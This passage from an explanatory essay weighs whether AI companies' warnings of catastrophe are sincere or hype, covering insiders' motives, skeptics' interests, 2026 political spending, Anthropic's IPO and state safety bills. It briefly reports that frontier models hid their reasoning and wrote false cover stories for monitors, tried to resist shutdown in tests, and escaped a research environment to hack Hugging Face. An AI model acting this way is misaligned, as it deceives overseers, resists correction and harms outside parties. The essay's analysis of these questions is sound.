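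He did still hold shares in OpenAI, and those shares would gain if warnings raise the value of AI companies in general. But his posts accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives as directly as they did Anthropic. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about what pressure to race would make it do later. His account is therefore much better evidence of what people at the companies believe than of misconduct.

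*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) makes the best case against taking Coxon's story at face value. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher who opposes the movement to slow AI down, accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but argues that Coxon was a committed believer before he entered the industry. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology. The college has reportedly received money from funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Goertzel also cites a report that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though he concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip".

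Coxon may return to the same circle. He told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo started after leaving OpenAI and which publishes AI forecasts. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's posts appeared, so he had clearly planned the announcement. paddo sensibly replies that anyone leaving with a message would do the same.

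Fame and a possible job in advocacy are real benefits, but a nonprofit salary is unlikely to make up for a pretraining researcher's pay and shares at a company about to go public. Goertzel's evidence also gives some support to Coxon's sincerity, because if Coxon feared AI in 2021, he didn't make up the fear in 2026 to become famous. The same evidence undermines the popular story that an ordinary programmer saw something terrible inside a laboratory. Coxon's case supports sincerity about as strongly as Kokotajlo's does, but unlike Hinton's, it gives little reason to think that work on the technology changed a skeptic's mind.

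Colleagues who kept their jobs supported Coxon. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A company promoting its products would be unlikely to advertise that. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

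Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, he gave up nothing by saying so. Coxon thought the companies might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei's plan, published the day before, said that pacing development did not mean halting training. Personal sacrifice is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity for the people who left than for the executives who agree with them. A critic can accept that Coxon was sincere and still ask why Amodei, who shares much of his diagnosis, continues to run the company.

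### Attacks on the companies

Many of the people who warn of AI catastrophe are plainly not on the same side as the companies that build AI, although Sacks's suggestion that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" assumes that they are. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The same nonprofit organized the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. The signers of the new statement include Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and several leaders of PauseAI, a protest group. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signers by November 24.

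*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the Center's three complaints. Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, yet presents it to investors as one of its main advantages. In February 2026 the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. It also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

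Safety groups released the statement the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which they would not have done if they were the company's publicity department. It came out even though the Center had taken a grant from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early Anthropic investor, and one signer, Geoffrey Irving, is chief scientist of Resolution, which the same funder supports. In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of the company back organizations that warn about AI. The report is a reason to ask where such groups get their money, but the statement shows that funding from an Anthropic investor doesn't reliably keep them silent about Anthropic.

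Critics can fairly reply that some signers compete with Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, Musk's AI company, and now runs River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, has advised xAI for a token salary. An attack on Anthropic could help any of these businesses. But competition doesn't explain most of the signatures, because the list is full of mathematicians, philosophers and other academics with no evident product to sell.

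The list is also a poor measure of how many people fear extinction. Steven Pinker, the first name on it, has argued for years that fears of an AI takeover are overblown. Guillaume Verdon, who signed under both his own name and his pseudonym, Beff Jezos, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". They could all sign because the text accuses one company of recklessness and hypocrisy without estimating the risk of catastrophe.

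The statement endorses part of the hype charge, accusing Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Many signers evidently think both that the danger is real and that Anthropic exploits it, and these views are consistent. The conflict is therefore a strong argument against the claim that companies and safety groups are running a coordinated campaign, but it is almost no defense of Anthropic's own marketing.

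A few days later, Mills (2026) reported conflict inside the companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates told Mills that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers had found these models difficult, sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring that reasoning. Some of the insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

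Staff also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

Anonymous sources can't collect fame or grants, and any who own shares would probably lose money if training stopped. But readers can't check what anonymous sources own, whom they work for or whether they have a grievance. Some of Mills's sources were outside the companies. The message that "our unreleased models are too powerful to let out" is also close to what Anthropic said when it restricted Mythos, and Altman called that marketing. Investors would take a leak with this message to mean that both companies are well ahead of what the public can see.

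In September, Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, argued that reports of models breaking their limits could be an unintentional way of showing off, even when the people reporting them were honestly worried. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarizes the discussion. Her colleague Sean O'Kane disagreed about recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which suggested to him that the companies didn't fully understand their own models. O'Kane explains the staff's motives better, since no publicist would plant the complaint that the bosses are out of touch. Korosec may still be right about the effect on investors, and her version of the charge doesn't require anyone to intend it.

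### Whether belief would hurt the business

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence. Governments that accepted their argument would forbid frontier developers to build what they are raising money to build. It is difficult to see their argument as a sales pitch, and the developers don't repeat it in full. According to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they "routinely downplay this issue". Its main example is Altman, who did not repeat his 2015 warning when he addressed Congress in 2023 and instead listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic effects.

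Coxon described the same habit in a post that paddo quotes, writing that executives choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. If he is right, they play down their fear in public. Ng's accusation requires the opposite, since an executive who was inventing the danger would sound more frightened in public than among colleagues.

But executives can choose how much fear to express, and to whom. Two weeks after he appeared before Congress, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. A company might gain if people believe that AI is extremely powerful and that only careful developers should build it, but lose if they conclude that nobody should. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should, so their sincerity and the commercial danger of their message don't tell us much about an executive who only calls for careful development.

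Investors may also be less sensitive to extinction risk than one would expect. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds, gold and farmland, so an investor who sees a 10 percent chance of that has no financial reason to prefer those assets. An investor who sees a 10 percent chance that a frightened Congress bans the company's main product does have a reason, because owning something else would avoid the loss. Korosec suspected that the market might even reward danger as a sign of technical leadership. The argument that a company's business suffers when people believe its warnings is therefore much stronger for lawmakers than for shareholders, and it does not rebut the charge that the warnings are hype meant to attract investment.

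None of the four arguments shows that the warnings are correct. In 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away property and left crops in the fields because they sincerely expected Christ to return that October, but they were wrong. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a personal judgment, and Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, objected that it had no calculation behind it that anyone could check.

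Yudkowsky and Soares accept that motives can't settle whether AI is dangerous. They write that asking whether CEOs can raise money by talking about danger reveals "a little about how much to trust the CEOs" but not much about the danger itself, and they ask readers to examine the arguments instead. That is good advice for people who can follow it, but most voters and legislators can't judge whether anyone will be able to control a machine smarter than its makers, so they have to decide which experts to believe. Hinton's late change of mind and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign help them decide, though neither is evidence about how a superintelligent machine would behave.

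## The interests of those who dismiss the risk

The counter-charge applies Sacks's suspicion to the people who dismiss catastrophic risk. Clark didn't name the people he accused of spending heavily to play AI down, but campaign filings and ethics disclosures now provide many names. Both camps include people with a stake in AI, and Amodei owns far more of the industry than most of his critics do. The camps differ mainly in which rules would hurt their businesses.

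### Investors, Nvidia and Meta

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI, Musk's xAI and many startups that build on other companies' models. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that living things fight to survive because they evolved to, and that software did not evolve. He also compared AI executives who ask for regulation to Yandle's bootleggers.

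Venture funds depend on a few young companies growing extremely fast, and a startup with ten employees can't easily follow different AI rules in every state. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", Andreessen wrote on X, in a post quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). But that complaint would be just as true if AI were dangerous, so it doesn't support his argument about evolution.

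Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use to train their models. It has little stake in which developer wins, but a pause in training or tighter export limits would cut its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), Huang wanted permission to sell chips around the world, and Sacks argued for it inside the White House. In May 2025 Sacks struck a deal to send 500,000 American chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion from it. Huang argued that export limits would only push Chinese companies to develop better chips. That argument is about competition, and it could be right whether or not AI poses a risk of extinction.

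Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2017 that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". For years Meta let anyone download its Llama models for free. A law that made developers responsible for what other people do with their models would have cost Meta much more than Anthropic, which keeps its models on servers it controls.

Some investors say the warnings are bad for business. Kahn reported that in August 2026 Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which Baker thought was hurting AI companies, and asked him to sound more positive. This is very direct evidence for the counter-charge, and it counts against the view that doomsaying is good marketing. Baker may overestimate the damage, though. In a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers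 in their area, but mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons.

### Sacks's investments

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture while he was an investor and a "special government employee", an unpaid temporary adviser who may keep a private job. The New York Times found that he held 708 technology investments, directly or through his firm, Craft Ventures, and that at least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. His filings labeled only 11 of those as AI interests. They listed the other 438 as software or hardware, although many of those companies advertise AI products and 41 have AI in their names.

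A federal criminal statute normally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. In 2025 the White House gave Sacks two waivers, one for AI and one for cryptocurrency, saying his remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. By then he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). They were also selling their stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI.

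Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that the job had "cost me a lot of money" and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict, Michigan Public reported. Outsiders can't check who is right about the money because the filings don't include the value of what he kept or the dates of his sales.

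His portfolio supports the counter-charge less than the total of 449 suggests. Sacks gave up his shares in several of the largest AI developers, and most of what he kept is in companies that use AI rather than train the most capable models, so a law like SB 53 would not apply to them. They need cheap models, fast adoption and few state rules on how businesses use AI. His investments therefore give him a strong reason to oppose the "state regulatory frenzy" he complained about, but a weaker one to deny that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

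### Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, who has called talk of AI threatening humanity "complete B.S.," is the hardest skeptic to dismiss as a lobbyist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He also spent twelve years at Meta, which he joined in December 2013 to build its AI research laboratory.

LeCun gives two main technical reasons. The first is that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn to predict text and don't acquire a reliable model of the physical world. The second is that errors accumulate, which he has illustrated in talks with a formula. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, a 500-word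 answer would stay on course less than 1 percent of the time. The weak point is the assumption that models never recover, because current models often correct their own mistakes.

LeCun's other argument applies to any future machine, however intelligent. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence doesn't produce this drive by itself. Stuart Russell usually answers that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee while it is off. LeCun responded that engineers would build in rules against dangerous behavior and fix faults as they appeared, as they do with other machines. They disagree about whether the early faults will be small enough to fix, which doesn't depend on LeCun's salary.

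Some of LeCun's opinions suited his employer, Meta, which released open models. In November 2025 he told a senator alarmed by an Anthropic report, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought they wanted to regulate open models out of existence. But he also kept telling students who wanted to build human-level AI not to work on language models, which went against Meta's interests because the company was spending billions of dollars on them.

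LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. His opinions didn't change. He now profits if investors believe that language models are a dead end, but he was already saying so at Meta, where it embarrassed his employer, so the new company isn't the reason he believes it.

The move is a much poorer test of his views on extinction. Meta had reason to want light regulation, and so does an AI startup, so his interest on that question hardly changed. There is also little record of his views from before Meta to compare, because few people were debating the subject in public before 2014. Bengio, who stayed at a university, came to agree with Hinton. That is some evidence against LeCun's conclusion, but it doesn't show that Meta's money produced it.

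### Political spending in 2026

The campaign money is easier to trace. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025, two months before Clark's essay. It wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state AI laws. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists a $25 million contribution from an Andreessen Horowitz company in February 2026, attributed equally to Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz. They had given the same amount in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

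Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors. The $80 million total in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) is the group's own figure as of June. The table below adds figures for its Democratic and Republican committees from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Meta runs separate committees, which *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* described in June.

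| Network | Money raised | Spent on races | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million in its super PACs | $37.6 million | Citation Needed |
| Meta's committees | $65 million in two committees, both still dormant in June | $1.9 million by June, through other committees | *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* |
| Public First | More than $80 million by June, by its own account | $26.4 million by December | Axios, Transformer |

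Neither of the two big networks is fully open about its money. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $60 million more than its super PACs have reported, and an affiliated nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made the same complaint about Public First Action, whose only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic.

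Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the money as support for candidates, but a spokesman for the group later told CNBC, in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), that it could be spent only on educating the public. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and barred its use in federal, state or local elections, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*. These limits matter less than they seem to, because once its educational work is paid for, the group can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

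Anthropic's staff have also given directly. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $1 million from Amodei and almost as much from a researcher, Peter Lofgren. Altogether, Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million this committee raised.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In that race, the side that warns about AI outspent the side that wants lighter rules by almost two to one, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

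These sums show how much the donors care about regulation, but little about their views on extinction. CNBC found that both networks support some safeguards, and that Public First's Brad Carson would accept a federal law overriding state ones if it were comprehensive enough. OpenAI fits neither camp. Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, Brockman pays for the campaign against strict rules, and the company has called Russell a "doomer" in court. Someone who trusts their own company more than legislators can believe that AI is very dangerous and still pay to keep the rules light.

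### Skeptics outside the industry

The counter-charge of self-interest is weak against academics. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and Emily Bender of the University of Washington have no evident stake in a company that regulation would hurt. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they can fairly ask to be judged on their arguments.

Mitchell, who argued beside LeCun in a 2023 public debate in Toronto, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit while common sense does not. She argues that a machine capable of turning the Earth into paperclip factories would surely understand that nobody wanted this. The usual reply is that a machine could understand what people want without acting on it, just as a con man can understand his victims well and still cheat them.

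In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, like electricity, because organizations are slow to hand important decisions to machines they don't trust. That would leave time to strengthen defenses. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, since there is no record of similar events and no accepted theory for calculating them. This is a fair criticism of figures like Hubinger's, but an unreliable estimate could also be too low. Their main argument also assumes that AI systems have only the power people choose to give them. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face gained power nobody had given them by first breaking out of a research environment.

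Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models in 2021, thinks the models string together likely words without understanding any of them. She argues that hype about catastrophe distracts from the harms AI already causes, and she wants companies held to account for those harms. If lawmakers followed her advice, AI firms would face more rules, so the counter-charge that people dismiss the risk to protect the industry from regulation is wrong about her.

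These critics do have interests of other kinds. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote one called *The AI Con*. Any of them would be embarrassed to announce that the technology was much more powerful than they had thought, just as Yudkowsky and Soares would be embarrassed to announce that everyone will probably be fine. Researchers who study biased hiring software also compete for grants and attention with researchers who study the loss of human control. Disclosure forms don't record how much a scholar's reputation would suffer from taking back a well-known opinion, though for some people that may matter more than shares would.

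The table sets out what the main groups would gain or lose if people believed them.

| Group | View of catastrophic risk | If people believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaders | Serious, but careful companies should keep building | Gain trust and perhaps an edge over rivals; lose heavily if governments go further and halt training |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks | Exaggerated, often to justify regulatory capture | Gain lower compliance costs and faster growth for the startups they own |
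| Nvidia | Exaggerated and damaging | Gains chip sales that limits on training or exports would prevent |
| Meta | Mostly plays it down | Gains freedom from state rules and from restrictions on open models |
| LeCun | Language models can't get there, and engineers can control what comes next | Gains investors and recruits for his company |
| Grant-funded safety researchers | Serious; some want development to stop | Gain funding and influence; may lose donations if AI shares fall |
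| Academic skeptics | Unlikely, too uncertain to guide policy, or a distraction | Gain readers, reputation and attention for their own research |

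## Whether warnings have brought companies money or favorable rules

Most versions of the hype charge assume that companies have gained from frightening talk, but a company can have a motive to exaggerate and gain nothing by it. By December 2026 it was possible to check parts of that assumption, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public and four bills on catastrophic risk had passed state legislatures.

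### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. American companies must file this document, which contains the prospectus, before they first sell stock. Risks to investors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). A chart in Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Warnings about extinction don't account for all of that length, since the risk section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, is 50,400 words long.

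According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, that its ability to measure their alignment might therefore decline, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. It also reported that its models had tried to resist shutdown in tests.

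The sentence about "existential risks to humanity" is milder than the headlines suggested. In it, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about what advanced AI could do without proper safeguards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic was playing the danger down. If fear attracted investors, the prospectus would probably contain more of it, but lawyers write prospectuses with future lawsuits in mind, so the tone is a poor guide to what executives told investors in meetings. The founders' letter to shareholders did present safety as a reason for the company to exist.

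Demand for the shares was strong. The first terms were 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*. A week later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders would sell 980 million shares at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company before fees. That total beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

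Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The closing price was 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

The first-day gain is weak evidence about warnings. It measures how far the shares rose above the price the banks had set the night before, and by then investors had known about the warnings for weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had reported the wording on September 29. The gain was also ordinary in size. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has tracked American listings since 1980, puts the average first-day gain at almost 19 percent.

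The sale does show that the warnings didn't scare off enough buyers to prevent a record. But the $83 share price doesn't show whether they helped, because we don't know what the shares would have sold for without them. If they would have sold for $90, the warnings cost Anthropic about $6.7 billion, and if they would have sold for $76, the warnings earned the company about that much.

Buyers also had an obvious financial reason to want the shares, and would have wanted them even if the company's chief executive had never mentioned extinction. Revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $11.5 billion, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter and notes that the company was profitable. Few companies have grown so fast at that size.

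### How investors talked about the danger

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts and investors whether warnings of AI catastrophe mattered to them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" and explained that whether a company might end civilization doesn't really come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger helped AI companies because businesses and governments would have to buy AI, otherwise an optional expense, to defend themselves against it. "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", he said of the attention the warnings attracted.

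Singh's argument is the best support from finance for the claim that companies hype AI's dangers to attract investment. It explains how warnings about hacking could help sales, since a bank can use a model to find flaws in its software before a criminal does. But it explains poorly how warnings about extinction would help, because no customer can buy private protection from an AI that has escaped human control.

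Others disagreed with Singh. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their shares. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert worried much more about an ordinary failure, such as the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published the same day, was a spoof list of risk factors that captured the mood. Neither the list nor Peck's interviews, in which analysts described how investors think, show that a warning changed what anyone bought.

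Better evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The Information reported in August 2026 that, at a meeting with investors and advisers that year, one director suggested the company try to win people over by talking about benefits such as drug discovery. Amodei refused, saying "The stakes here are more existential". The company later ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones. The director and the investor Gavin Baker evidently thought a more cheerful message would serve the company better. Amodei may have judged the market better than they did, but a director would have been less likely to propose the opposite of doomsaying if it were an established sales technique.

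### How to separate fear from everything else

Comparing the dates of warnings and investments can't establish whether warnings attract money. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in one fortnight around the start of June 2026, both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models to date and filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed, and critics accused the company of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). If an investor had bought in during that fortnight, the timing alone would not show whether the warning, the model or the filing was responsible.

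Economists usually isolate the effect of news on share prices with an event study. They first use a period before the news to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and then calculate how far it departs from that pattern when the news arrives:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* is the share's usual daily drift and *b* is its sensitivity to the market. If *a* is zero, *b* is 1.5 and the market falls 2 percent, the share should fall 3 percent. A fall of only 1 percent is then an abnormal return of plus 2 percentage points. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the estimated effect of the news.

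*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this method to 29 releases of frontier models. From the release day through the fifth trading day after it, the shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive by 1.73 percentage points. The gap shrank to 0.93 points after adjustment for other known patterns in stock returns. Releases of capable models therefore seem to affect share prices, and researchers could use the same method to test a list of warnings.

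No published event study appears to have tested whether an AI company's warnings raise its value. The nearest work, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they covered. It then tested whether shares that respond to each kind of news earn different returns on average. Of the four kinds tested, only news about misinformation had a consistent effect. Because the paper looks at newspaper coverage and the whole stock market, it can't show whether a warning from Anthropic raises Anthropic's value.

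An event study of warnings would face practical problems. Anthropic has traded only since November 19, and the model-release study used prices going back 250 trading days, so the same method won't work on Anthropic's shares until late 2027. Warnings also leak before they are published. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) starts counting returns 15 days before a model's release, but a window that long would still have missed the first report of the prospectus warning, which came 27 days before the filing. The most useful events would be warnings that a company didn't schedule, such as Coxon's resignation. But a fall in the share price afterward might reflect fear of regulation, or a belief that the company was losing its staff, rather than fear of AI.

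An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give professional investors the same accounts and product descriptions for an AI company and ask what they would pay for its shares. A random third would also read a warning of catastrophe from the chief executive, another third would read an equally impressive account of the model's abilities that didn't mention danger, and the rest would read neither. The second group is needed because a warning implies that the product is powerful as well as dangerous. If the first two groups would pay the same price, then the mention of danger added nothing to it.

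### Who supported the bills

The evidence on rules is more concrete because companies take public positions on bills. The four bills below all concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and each also sets a financial threshold.

| Bill | Financial threshold | Positions of frontier developers | Other opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Model cost over $100 million to train | Elon Musk of xAI in favor; Anthropic mildly favorable after amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta against | Andreessen Horowitz, Andrew Ng | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
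| California SB 53 (2025) | Annual revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Anthropic in favor; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead | TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Over $100 million spent on training; later changed to revenue over $500 million | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version the governor signed | Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Law |
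| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Annual revenue over $500 million | Anthropic and OpenAI in favor | TechNet, Chamber of Progress, Computer and Communications Industry Association | Passed 110–0 and 52–5; awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 |

SB 1047, the strictest American bill on AI catastrophe, would have required safety plans, outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. Most of the largest companies opposed it, including those of Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction a year earlier. Their opposition suggests that they did not want burdensome rules as a way to keep out small rivals.

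That is strong evidence against the charge that OpenAI and Google warn of catastrophe to win favorable rules. But it is also consistent with the companies profiting from alarming statements while opposing any law based on them.

Anthropic asked California's lawmakers to weaken SB 1047, in particular by removing most of the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and they largely agreed. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. In June 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark worried publicly that the RAISE Act might hurt smaller companies, an objection that a company trying to crush startups would be unlikely to raise. The bill's sponsors replied that they had written it to exempt smaller companies.

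The thresholds support the same conclusion. According to the law firm Akerman, SB 315 would cover perhaps a dozen companies, but not startups or businesses that only use AI. SB 53 only partly exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, though Amodei said it exempts them. If they train a model above the computing threshold, they must still publish some information about it and report serious incidents. As computing gets cheaper each year, more small developers will exceed the fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the revenue threshold will matter more over time.

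Ng's complaint about open models is harder to dismiss, at least for SB 1047. A startup might be exempt itself but depend on a free model from Meta. If Meta stopped releasing models because it feared lawsuits over what strangers did with them, the startup would suffer from a law that didn't apply to it. SB 53 and its successors mostly require disclosure, so they create much less of that risk. The size limits that protected small companies also contributed to SB 1047's veto. Newsom wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as large ones.

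A rule could also favor Anthropic over other large developers. SB 315 would require yearly audits by outsiders with no financial interest in the developer, and a company with a large safety staff should find these audits easier. But Akerman presumes that every developer the bill covers already has safety policies, and the highest fine, $3 million, is trivial for companies of this size. Anthropic took in that much about every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, still objected that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

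The companies may have gained mild rules. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company now wanted a series of similar state laws, and Akerman suggests that this may reflect a wish for one national standard. A developer that expects some regulation will prefer disclosure rules to liability, and similar state laws to fifty different ones. Such rules are somewhat favorable to companies, but a company doesn't need to predict extinction to get them, and calm reassurance would seem a better way to argue for them.

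Nobody can yet say whether these laws have driven any company out of business. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and SB 315's main requirements would start in 2028.

### What the companies paid in 2026

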